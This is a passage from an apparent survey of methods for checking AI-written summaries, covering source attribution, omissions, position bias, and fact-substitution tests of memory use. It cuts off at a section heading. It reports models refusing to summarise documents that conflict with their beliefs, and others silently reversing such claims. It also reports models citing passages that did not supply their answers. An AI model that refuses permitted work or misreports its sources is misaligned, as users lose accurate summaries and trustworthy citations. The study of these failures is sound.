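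These scores measure how well each method finds the sentences that people thought useful for writing the summary. The annotators knew nothing about the model's computation, so the scores don't measure how well a method finds the sentences that PEGASUS used. Perplexity gain also scored highest, at 0.77, on the XSum summaries that came with the articles. Journalists wrote those, so a method can agree with the labels without revealing how a summary was written.

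Another experiment shows more directly that the labels miss something. Suhara and Alikaniotis deleted every non-source sentence and had PEGASUS and BART summarise what was left. The annotators had judged the remaining sentences enough to write the summary, but on XSum, PEGASUS's ROUGE score against the original summary fell from 53.4 to 48.4, and BART's fell from 50.3 to 47.3. On CNN/DailyMail, both scores rose slightly. Given one full article, PEGASUS correctly reported that the Conservatives had taken control of Derbyshire County Council, but given only the source sentences, it added a "delighted" party leader whose name does not appear in the article.

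The deleted sentences had therefore affected what the models wrote, even though a person would not need them. Suhara and Alikaniotis suggest that such sentences give the model context and make it more confident. The shortened articles also differed from the models' training articles, which may explain part of the decline. Either way, a tool that highlighted only the sentences the annotators chose would leave out some that influenced the summary.

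The ranking of methods may differ for newer models. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested two models on radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. Embedding matches scored 32 to 40 out of 100, barely above random links, while an attention-based method scored 88 to 97. This is weak evidence against embeddings in general, because the ones tested came from the summarisers' own input encoders and from CLIP, a model built to match images with captions, and because another language model supplied the reference labels.

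### What analysts made of the matches

People who use summaries in their work care less about whether a suggested passage agrees with labels than about whether it helps them check the summary. B and colleagues asked three analysts to judge the passages that an embedding model and an entailment model each suggested for 30 sentences from human-written summaries of news articles. The analysts found that the embedding model's suggestions gave better support.

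The embedding program's suggestions were also more likely to conflict with the summary. When each program suggested one source sentence, the analysts marked 10% of the embedding matches and none of the entailment matches as refuting the summary. When each suggested three, because a summary sentence may combine several source sentences, the figures were 10% and 7%. The extra sentences improved support overall, but some were only loosely relevant.

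Many of these conflicts did not mean the summary was wrong. The articles covered events over time, and a match could come from a report written before the facts changed. An example in the analysts' instructions pairs a summary sentence about turtle poaching in Malaysia with a passage about poaching in Mexico, which is closely related but cannot be used to check whether the summary is right.

B and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-3.5 summaries with those from the system that rewrites an extract. Embedding matches supported the rewritten extracts better on all three collections. On the news articles, the share marked as refuting was 5.6% for the rewritten extracts and 13.3% for the ordinary summaries. But the comparison favoured the extracts, because for them the program searched only about five sentences and offered three. The analysts also differed widely. In one task, one marked 12 refutations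 and another marked none.

### Matching part of a sentence

A reader who doubts only the words "six weeks" needs the passages that bear on those words, not every passage related to A. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader select part of a summary and then finds the matching words in the source. A language model rewrites the selected words as a fact that makes sense on its own, much as Rashkin and colleagues paraphrase a sentence before testing it. A model then looks for source passages that establish this fact.

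For summaries of several documents, the method cut the text to check from an average of 1,682 content words, the full set of sources, to 32. But the shorter text often did not support the fact. An automatic entailment check found that the full sources supported 84.5% of the rewritten facts and the selected passages supported 49.7%. When Hirsch and colleagues checked 20 examples of each kind themselves, the figures were 91.5% and 39.0%.

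When the selected passages didn't fully support a fact, they were often missing context. In one example, they covered the "issues" that a fact mentioned but not the words "Supreme Court". Highlighting only S4, "Tickets already sold will be refunded", would cause the same problem, because a reader needs S1 to know that the tickets are for the Eiffel Tower.

### What a highlighted match tells the reader

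A highlight shows where to start reading, but unless the tool sets a minimum score, every summary sentence will have a best match, even if the model invented the sentence. In a long source, that match may look good by chance. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to questions in Chinese, where each sentence could have come from a web page, the user's question or the model's own knowledge. Comparing an answer sentence with every input sentence identified the right type of source only 50% of the time. The web pages had thousands of sentences and the questions only two or three, so the best match was too often from a web page. Using only the best passage from each document raised accuracy to 73%.

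A missing highlight is also weak evidence. A word-matching tool would highlight nothing for B, although S4 supports part of it. If a tool links A to S1 and S2, the reader can quickly see that S2 contains "expects" and A does not, but the similarity score will not show whether that difference matters.

Matching a summary sentence to source sentences doesn't show how the model came to write it, because word overlap and embedding similarity depend only on the two texts being compared.

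## What a summary leaves out or changes

Entailment checks and matching tools both start from a sentence in the summary, so neither can find an omission. If the model rewrote sentences A and B so that the source supported every word, the summary would pass, but it would still leave out unions' statement in S3 that the inspection had been postponed twice.

### Checking from the source to the summary

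To find omissions, a checker has to list the facts in the source and check whether the summary establishes each one. This is an entailment check with the two texts swapped, so the summary serves as the evidence.

| Fact in the source | Covered by A and B? |
|---|---|
| The top floor will close (S1) | Yes |
| The tower was completed in 1889 (S1) | Yes |
| The closure starts on 3 March (S1) | No |
| The closure is for repairs (S1) | No |
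| The operator expects the work to take six weeks (S2) | Partly: "expects" is missing |
| Unions say the inspection had been postponed twice (S3) | No |
| Tickets already sold will be refunded (S4) | Partly: the limit to tickets already sold is missing |

The sentence-by-sentence check had already caught the two partly covered facts, but the three missing facts had left it nothing to check.

A summary is supposed to leave things out, so these three gaps are not necessarily errors. Someone planning to visit on 10 March needs the closing date. A journalist covering workplace safety would care most about the union complaint, which a tourist could do without. Which facts are important depends on the reader or the task, so it can't be determined from the source alone.

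Doctors who use AI summaries of patient records complain more about omissions than inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries written by GPT-4. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. The physicians commented on whatever they noticed, so the true number of omissions may be higher. Some of the missing information may never have reached the model, because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, far fewer than current models can. Kahl and colleagues think the tool's single fixed prompt also contributed, since emergency doctors and primary care doctors look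 for different things in the same record.

One way to set a standard is to learn it from what people have included in the past. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, did this with 5,000 hospital admissions, for which clinicians had written their own summaries. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence in the notes by whether its content appeared in the clinician's summary. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences of a new record a clinician would include. The program takes the K sentences with the highest predictions and has a language model check whether the AI summary covers them:

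$$\text{omissions} = \mathrm{TopK}(R; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{ s \in R : f_{\text{cov}}(s, y) = 0 \}$$

Here R is the set of sentences in the record and y is the summary. For each sentence, f_sal is the predicted probability that a clinician would include it, and f_cov is 0 when the summary does not cover the sentence. Lin and colleagues set K to 100.

Two clinicians then reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one judged 141 of the 250 candidates to be clinically meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71. When GPT-5-mini estimated importance from a prompt instead, the figures were 83 and 17. Learning from past summaries therefore matched the clinicians' judgments better, although the two often disagreed. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written note on each candidate's context, which may have influenced them. Nobody read the full records to count the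 omissions that the program missed. If clinicians have habitually left something out of past summaries, the program will learn to treat it as unimportant.

Even when the important facts are known, it can be hard to tell whether a summary covers them. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a way to check this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in whether they included one chosen fact. The method changes that fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes under a language model. The likelihood should drop more if the summary states the fact. Across four models, the method had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it. Guessing would give 50%, and the best method that only compared texts, an entailment check with a small model, scored 64%. However, the method's score also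 changed when the fact was merely reworded. After Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for this, a simpler version of the method scored only 59% to 62%.

### From one summary to many

A single summary doesn't show why the model left out S3. The model may neglect sentences in the middle of a text, tend to drop complaints, or have treated S3 as irrelevant to visitors. The omission may also be due to chance, in which case the model could mention the unions the next time it runs.

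A program can still give a convincing reason for an omission. In *Enhancing the Explainability of Transformer-Based Abstractive Summarization Models*, Panawenna (2025) used attention or gradients to find source sentences that seemed to have little influence on a summary, and kept those that contained key phrases. ChatGPT-4o then explained what the summary had omitted and why. Medical professionals rated these explanations 3.17 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.16 for explanations that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the source and summary alone. Panawenna also measured how much the explanations overlapped with the omitted content. Neither test could show whether the stated reasons were the real ones, and ChatGPT-4o had not written the summaries it was explaining.

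The possible reasons lead to different predictions about other summaries. For example, if the model neglects the middle of a text, it should do so whatever the middle contains. This behaviour is usually called *position bias*, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) defines as sensitivity to where information appears in the input, beyond its content.

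Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, looked for position bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four open models. Most inputs were five documents, or one scientific paper cut into five sections. A small checker, MiniCheck, scored each summary sentence against each document separately. The researchers then assigned each sentence to the document that supported it best and used only that score, to measure how well the source supported what a summary said about each document, regardless of how much it said. Without this step, a summary of five sentences, each fully supported by a different document, would have scored 20% for every document.

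On four collections, summary sentences about the first and last documents were generally better supported than those about the middle ones, which gives a U-shaped curve. Exceptions included the Mixtral models, which mainly favoured the beginning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did best on the middle of very long inputs. The curve describes errors in what the summaries included, so it does not show that the models left out more from the middle.

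Newer models may behave differently. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), a general study of language models, found strong position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, had almost none.

### Reordering the source

A summariser can favour early sentences without having a position bias. News articles usually give the main facts first, so a summariser that chose facts only by importance would take many of them from the opening, as would a good human editor. Position and importance vary together in articles that follow this order, so summarising more of them will not separate the effects of the two.

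An experimenter can separate the effects of position and importance by reordering the source. For the news item, the experimenter could move S3 to the front and generate 20 summaries of each version. If 12 of the 20 mentioned the unions when S3 came first, and 4 of the 20 did when it came third, the move would have raised the rate of mention by 40 percentage points. Importance could not explain the difference, because the sentence would be the same in both versions. However, reordering can damage a text. In this case, someone who read S3 first would not know which inspection it referred to.

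Wan and colleagues changed the order of the documents that GPT-4o summarized. They treated the documents most similar to a reference summary as the most important, and put these at the start, in the middle or at the end. The table gives the average support score of the resulting summaries, out of 100.

| Collection | Important documents at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
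| MultiNews (news) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (scientific abstracts) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents per input) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
| ArXiv (sections of one paper) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (sections of one paper) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |

The middle was the worst position on MultiNews and MultiXScience, though only slightly on MultiNews. For single papers, the middle was the best position by a small margin, even though papers in their normal order had produced a U-shaped curve. This may be because the middle sections of a paper are harder to summarise accurately wherever they appear. On SummHay, the end scored almost 22 points higher than the start, and Wan and colleagues suggest that models focus on the end of very long inputs.

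The checker can also have a position bias. When Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the documents at once and asked it to judge summaries, reordering the documents changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a bias in the summariser, which is a good reason to check the summary against each document separately.

In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) grouped 120 news articles about abortion into 40 sets of similar length, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible article orders, which gave 240 summaries. Ma then compared each summary with its three articles, using ROUGE-L for shared wording, BERTScore for similarity of meaning and SummaC for how well the articles supported the summary.

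Summaries were closer to an article, as measured by BERTScore, when it came first than when it came second or third, with no significant difference between second and third. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores for articles in favour (η² = 0.072) and neutral articles (η² = 0.071), and about 4% for articles against (η² = 0.038). The effect of position on ROUGE-L and SummaC scores was not significant.

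Ma's result is evidence of a modest tilt towards the first article, in one model and on one topic. It does not show that the summaries left out more facts from the other two. The significance levels are approximate because the statistical test treated the scores as independent, although each article appeared in six summaries.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports a similar experiment with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, in which their order typically changed ROUGE-1 scores by less than 0.02. This may not conflict with Ma's finding, since Ma found no significant effect on shared wording either.

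### Changes that follow from training

A summary can also alter a fact instead of dropping it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, investigated whether models do this more often when a source conflicts with what they learned in training. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except for the claim, which agreed with the models' beliefs in one and conflicted with them in the other. Each model summarised every document in one sentence, and another model judged whether the summary reported the claim as written. Adding a separate disclaimer was acceptable. The main measure was

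$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{reported as written} \mid \text{agreeing claim}) - P(\text{reported as written} \mid \text{conflicting claim})$$

All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models often had larger gaps. Llama-3.1's gap, for example, was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. The gap was close to zero on political, historical and unsettled scientific questions, where the models had no firm belief.

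Models with large gaps failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of conflicting documents about safety-related subjects, such as health misinformation and social bias, and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. One version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. Unlike a refusal, a silent reversal is not obvious to the reader, though an entailment check against the source should catch it.

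Some of the failures are debatable. If a document stated that a study had "confirmed" something, the judge failed a summary that used "claims" or added "according to the document". Many readers would accept "according to the document", which is almost exactly the wording of the test for support that Rashkin and colleagues proposed. Such softened wording was the most common failure when seven models summarised 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim. High rates of silent reversal have been found only for documents written like confident research reports.

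Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 saved after successive stages of training to find out when the gap arises. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the answer labelled as better in each pair. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. The table gives the gap after each stage, in percentage points.

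| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap grew most during DPO in all four models. In Tulu-3 70B, silent reversals on safety-related documents rose from 6.2% to 46.9% at this stage. But the stages differ in both data and algorithm, so the table cannot show which caused the increase.

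Zahraei and colleagues therefore ran the training themselves on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without the safety data. Removing that data reduced the gap on safety-related documents by 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 after DPO. The overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because the models did slightly worse on factual and mathematical documents. In another experiment, they repeated DPO on Tulu-3 8B using pairs in which the preferred answer accurately summarised a conflicting document. This halved the gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The choice of preference data clearly matters, but they did not test whether another algorithm would have learned the same behaviour from the original data.

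Telling a model to report only what the document states does not reliably improve accuracy. The instruction raised the median model's accuracy on conflicting documents by 8.8 points, but four of the fifteen models did worse. Gemma-3 12B dropped 6.6 points. Before, it had often reported a claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer, which the instruction ruled out.

### A regularity and the mechanism behind it

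Repeated comparisons like these can establish a regularity in a model's behaviour, but they don't show what computation inside the model produces it. With 940 pairs of documents, chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 32 points, and anyone who gives the same model similar documents should expect similar results. The same gap could arise because the model represents a claim as false and then avoids repeating it, or because the familiar version of the claim is just the more probable wording, having appeared so often in the training data.

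Ma's experiment shows that the order of the articles affects Gemini's summaries, but it cannot show why they lean towards the first article. The model may give more weight to early text, or it may tend to begin its summary with the first article, and that opening may then influence the sentences that follow.

A general pattern in a model's summaries doesn't establish why it left something out of a particular one. Even if a model usually leaves out the third sentence of a news item, it may have done so for a different reason in this case.

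Evidence about a mechanism must come from inside the model. Zahraei and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B's internal states as it processed the two versions of a document, and found that at one layer the states differed almost entirely along a single direction. When the researchers removed the component along that direction, the model reported the claim accurately in 11 of 12 cases where it had previously failed. This is good evidence that the component helps cause the changes in Gemma, but the test was small and does not show how the model computes the component or whether other models have anything similar.

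## Whether a supported sentence came from the passage that supports it

S1 supports the date 1889 in sentence A, but the model may have recalled the date from training instead of taking it from S1. A statement's origin is the source of its content, which can be a passage in the source text, the model's parametric memory, or both.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Researchers use the word "attribution" for two tasks, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named separately in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that confirm a statement because they contain the same words, a paraphrase of it, or information that implies it. Contributive attribution identifies sources that influenced the model to make the statement.

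Worledge and colleagues formally define contributive attribution for training documents. Whether a document contributed to an output depends on what the model would have produced if it had been trained without that document. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. The document contributed if the model would otherwise have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing. They suggest similarly asking what the model would have written without the documents in its prompt, such as the source of a summary.

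A source can corroborate a statement without contributing to it. An encyclopedia article published after a model's training could confirm the date 1889, but it could not have influenced the model unless someone put it in the prompt. Conversely, methods that trace outputs to training documents sometimes identify influential documents whose content is unrelated to the output. In summarisation, Suhara and Alikaniotis found that PEGASUS produced different summaries after they deleted sentences that people had considered unnecessary.

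Matching tools and entailment checks perform corroborative attribution. Worledge and colleagues point out that its results do not depend on which model produced the output.

### The argument from identical outputs

This independence from the model leads to a general argument about what source checking can establish:

1. A comparison uses only the source and the summary.
2. Different processes can produce the same summary of the same source.
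3. The comparison therefore gives the same verdict whichever process took place, so the verdict cannot show which one did.

A comparison is a function f(x, y) of the source x and the summary y. If copying and recall would both have produced the same y, then f(x, y) is the same in both cases, so the comparison cannot distinguish them. A more accurate checker would not help, because "supported" is the correct verdict in both.

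The first premise holds for matching tools, entailment checks, and a person who compares the two texts without using any knowledge of the model.

The Berlin example from Wallat and colleagues makes the second premise plausible, and *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a real case from summarisation. PEGASUS summarised a 2015 CNN article about a trip to Iowa and wrote "Vice President Joe Biden", as the article did. Its training data also included text from 2015, so the title could have come from the article or from the training data. When PEGASUS summarised a 2021 article that called Biden "President", it still wrote "Vice President Joe Biden". The model could evidently produce the old title when the article didn't contain it, so it could have done the same when it summarised the 2015 article.

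The argument covers one summary of one source. Two processes that give the same result on the original source may give different results when the source changes, as they did for Biden.

### Whether a match is still evidence

One could object that a match surely counts for something. Few people would believe that a model had invented "six weeks" and happened to agree with S2. This is right, and Bayes' rule shows how much a match should count:

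$$P(\text{source} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{P(\text{source})\,P(\text{match} \mid \text{source})}{P(\text{source})\,P(\text{match} \mid \text{source}) + P(\text{memory})\,P(\text{match} \mid \text{memory})}$$

These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose that, before seeing the summary, a reader thinks the model is equally likely to take a detail from the source or from memory, and that a model using the source always reproduces the detail correctly. A model using only its memory would write "1889" with probability 0.9, because the date is famous, and "six weeks" with probability 0.01, because the closure is recent news.

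| Detail | Chance that memory alone would produce it | Belief in the source before the match | Belief after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45) = 53% |
| six weeks | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 99% |

The match on "six weeks" is very strong evidence that the model used the source, but the match on "1889" is very weak evidence. A reader who was already 90% sure that the model used the source for the date would be only 91% sure after seeing the match.

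The objection does not refute the argument from identical outputs, because comparing the two texts gives a match in both rows. Telling the rows apart requires an estimate of what the model could have written without the source, which nobody can get from the two texts alone. A reader who knows that the closure was announced after the model's training can make that estimate with some confidence, but would be guessing about a fact that the model may or may not have learned.

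### Statements with more than one origin

The calculation also assumes that each detail has a single origin, but a sentence often has more than one. In sentence A, the closure and its length almost certainly came from the news item, while the date could have come from either place. It therefore makes more sense to ask where a claim or a word came from than where a whole sentence did.

A single word in a summary can draw on both the article and the model's training. Xu and Durrett studied a BART summary that began by reporting that David Cameron had urged Londoners to vote Conservative. BART needed the article to predict "Cameron", and a method for scoring the input words traced the prediction mainly to the phrase "the prime minister warned". If the method was right, BART got the speaker's office from the article and his name from training. The same summary contained the word "mayoral", which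 BART did not copy from any one place in the article and which Xu and Durrett attribute to a vague combination of information.

In other cases, the model's memory and S1 may each be sufficient. If a model would give "1889" a probability of 0.9 without S1 and 0.99 with it, memory already makes the date likely, S1 makes it more likely, and there may be no single correct answer to where it came from.

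Memory can also help a model understand a source without supplying any of the content. *MemoReason* (2026) tested this with reasoning questions about documents in which some real names had been swapped for fictitious ones. Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all became less accurate as the share of swapped names rose towards half, although the documents kept to the same rules. Accuracy partly recovered beyond that point. One likely reason is that half-changed documents contain new claims about names the model still recognises, which conflict with its memory.

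### Replacing a fact in the source

If the source and the model's memory agree, an experimenter can change the source so that they disagree, a method called fact substitution. For the news item, the experimenter could change 1889 to 1893 in S1 and ask for a new summary. If the model wrote "built in 1893", it must have used S1, since its training would not have taught it that date. If it wrote "built in 1889", the date came from memory. If the new summary left out the date, the test would be inconclusive.

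In a test of origin, the replacement must meet the same conditions that Karkehabadi and colleagues set for their test for omissions, which also changes a fact in the source. It must alter the claim rather than reword it, keep the same type of fact and grammatical form, and remain plausible. One of their examples changes "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds". If S1 dated the tower to 1589, a model might not use the date because it is obviously wrong, even if it normally copies dates from the source.

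### How often cited answers came from memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used fact substitution on a large scale, but on answers to questions instead of summaries. They gave six open models 800 factual questions each from the ASQA collection. Each question came with five retrieved passages, and the prompt taught the models to cite them. A program looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages but not in the question. It then replaced that number throughout the passages and asked the question again.

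The program labelled the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false number, and as coming from memory if it repeated the original number. It left answers undecided if they gave neither number, or both without comment.

| Model | Claims from memory | Decided claims | Share from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% |
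| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% |

The passages therefore determined the number in the large majority of cases. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, although the differences between the three largest are uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to the other claims, so a citation did not show whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

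In one case, edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of those passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the same model repeated that date. The iPhone answer is wrong, but it shows that the model used the passages.

The rates depend heavily on how far the program moved a date. Abbas and colleagues tried three distances on two of the models:

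| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may be right to repeat the true date when the passages are wrong by 150 years. Abbas and colleagues accept this and say the test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change is the best guide to what happens with ordinary passages, because it makes the new date most plausible. Even with that change, a model might take a date from the original passage but not from the changed one, and the program would wrongly label the claim as coming from memory.

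The largest Qwen model often noticed the changes. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, it reported both the false number and the true one and said that the passages seemed wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it answered 2029, the year given in the passages, and added that the dates looked unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's share of claims from memory would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

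The measured rate of memory use also depended heavily on details of the procedure. The first version of the program changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 might have read the year in the title, but the program would have labelled the claim as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues discovered the problem when people who could not see the program's labels disagreed with 18 of 97 of them, 15 for this reason. After they changed the titles too and dropped cases where the number appeared in the question, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier substitution experiments that left the original fact visible somewhere in the source may have overestimated the use of memory in the same way.

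The share from memory also depended on the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% when the prompt contained no example answers and 12.6% when it contained four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

### Why the entailment checks failed

Abbas and colleagues then asked whether anyone could tell, without repeating the experiment, which claims came from memory. They first tried an entailment check, using a small model trained for the purpose. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random claim from memory as less supported than a random claim from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. The check scored between 45% and 55% on the six models, and three other checkers did little better. Given only the passage cited for each claim, the first check scored 53% on Qwen2.5-7B.

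They call this failure structural, arguing that a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation will pass any test of support. If so, no improvement to the checker could help.

That explanation does not fit the experiment. The program had removed the true number from every passage, so a claim from memory could not agree with the passage it cited. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claim's number, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. Simply searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. A competent entailment checker should have done so too, since it only had to detect mismatches such as a year given as 1952 in the passage and 1977 in the claim.

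The checker instead gave the claims from memory a higher average score, 0.329 compared with 0.214. Both averages are low, even though almost all the lower-scoring claims cited a passage containing their number. The most likely explanation is that the checkers judged these claims poorly, perhaps because they gave too little weight to numbers, as many embedding models do. The experiment tested only four small checkers, so it does not establish a limit on entailment checking in general.

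The structural argument does apply to the original, unedited passages. The passage about the film presumably gives 1977, and the model would give the same answer whether it read the year or remembered it. A perfect checker would correctly pass the answer in both cases. No experiment is needed to show this, because the outputs are identical. In everyday use a reader has only the unedited passages, so the practical advice of Abbas and colleagues still holds: a passed entailment check does not show whether the model used the passage.

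The most successful method tested compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored 79% on average. ContextCite, which removes parts of the input, scored 51% on the one model it was tested on. Even the best method mainly detected whether the model already knew the number, not whether it used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of these. Among claims the model already knew, the best method's score fell to 65%.

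These figures also suggest realistic values for the invented probabilities above. Without passages, the six models produced the right number for 33% to 84% of the claims from memory and 10% to 60% of the claims from the passages. Many matches in this experiment were therefore closer to "1889" than to "six weeks". But even odds would be too low a starting point for Qwen2.5-7B, because it followed the passages for 87% of the numbers it already knew.

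### From answers to summaries

The argument from identical outputs also applies to summaries, because it concerns only the information a comparison uses. The percentages do not apply, because a question such as "When was the first iPhone made?" requires one fact and may prompt the model to recall it, while a summariser can choose among many facts and leave out a doubtful one.

The kind of summary probably matters too. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, and varied the task. The contradictions made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but they lowered every model's accuracy when the task required paraphrase or inference, even with instructions to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points, when the contradiction was implausible,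 such as a claim that a dance party had caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos.

Passages also influenced answers that were supposed to come from memory. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage, a plausible contradiction reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, while an implausible one reduced it only to 71.8%. Like the experiment with dates, this suggests that models follow a source more readily when its claims are believable. Sun and colleagues did not test summarisation, but their results suggest that models should draw less on memory when they copy a source into a summary than when they rewrite it.

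Experiments on older summarisers gave similar results. Cheang and colleagues selected news articles from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned politicians whose positions had changed since the models' training. PEGASUS included outdated information in 39.8% of its summaries of BBC articles, but in only 3.9% of its summaries of CNN articles. For the BBC articles it had learned from highly abstractive example summaries, and for the CNN articles from examples that mostly copied the text. The articles were chosen to provoke this error, so the rates for ordinary news would be lower. A model without PEGASUS's general pre-training still included outdated information in 33.3% of its BBC summaries, which suggests that much of this information came from the summarisation examples.

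Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, swapped the names in short biographies but kept the stated nationalities. In a French sprinter's biography, they replaced "Antoine Richard" with "Naoki Tsukahara". BART's summary then stated that the athlete was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father, though neither detail was in the text. When the new name was Asian, 27.1% of BART's summaries gave the nationality associated with the name instead of the one in the biography, compared with 2.8% when the new name was American. For PEGASUS, which copied much more from the text, the figures were 4.6% and 0.6%.

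These errors combine a name from the biography with a nationality from training. They do not require any memory of a particular person. The pattern was similar for names that Ladhak and colleagues took from outside Wikipedia, so they conclude that BART had learned a general association between names and countries. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, changed the names and pronouns in news articles and found a related case. When the person in one article became "Melissa Levin", BART's summary called her the company's first female executive, though the article did not. Overall, however, changing a person's gender had almost no effect on whether the summaries mentioned them.

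For current models, the closest test on summaries is Zahraei and colleagues' comparison of paired documents. Some summaries reversed a document's claim without saying so, which is good evidence that training influenced them. But the rate of reversals varied too much between models for a single figure to describe summarisers in general. The documents also concerned disputed or false claims, which a model may treat differently from a date or a name.

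Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, measured the effect of substitution on a summariser's probabilities. They chose names that the underlying language model could predict without the article, then replaced each name in both the article and its human-written summary. Their measure was the fall in the probability of the correct name:

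$$M_{CL} = P(e_o \mid D_o, S_{o,<t}) - P(e_c \mid D_c, S_{c,<t})$$

Here D_o is the original article, S_{o,<t} is the summary up to the name, and e_o is the first token of the name. The terms with c are their counterparts after the replacement. A summariser that took names only from the article should have a value near zero. For PEGASUS, the value was between 0.55 and 0.63 on XSum and between 0.24 and 0.30 on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries copy more. It was highest when the language model assigned the new name a low probability. Some of the fall may occur because the edited articles are odd, so it does not directly measure how often PEGASUS used its memory.

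Song and colleagues found that a different way of selecting words raised PEGASUS's average support score on ordinary XSum articles from 32.9 to 34.1, but replacing a name still lowered the score by almost as much as before (1.76 points instead of 1.79). They then trained PEGASUS on articles with replaced names. On a harder set of replacements, this cut the fall in probability from 0.73 to 0.13, while the support score on ordinary articles barely moved, from 32.9 to 33.3. An evaluator who checked only ordinary summaries against their articles would have seen almost no difference between the two versions of PEGASUS, although the retrained version followed the article's names far more closely.

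## Removing source passages to measure their contribution

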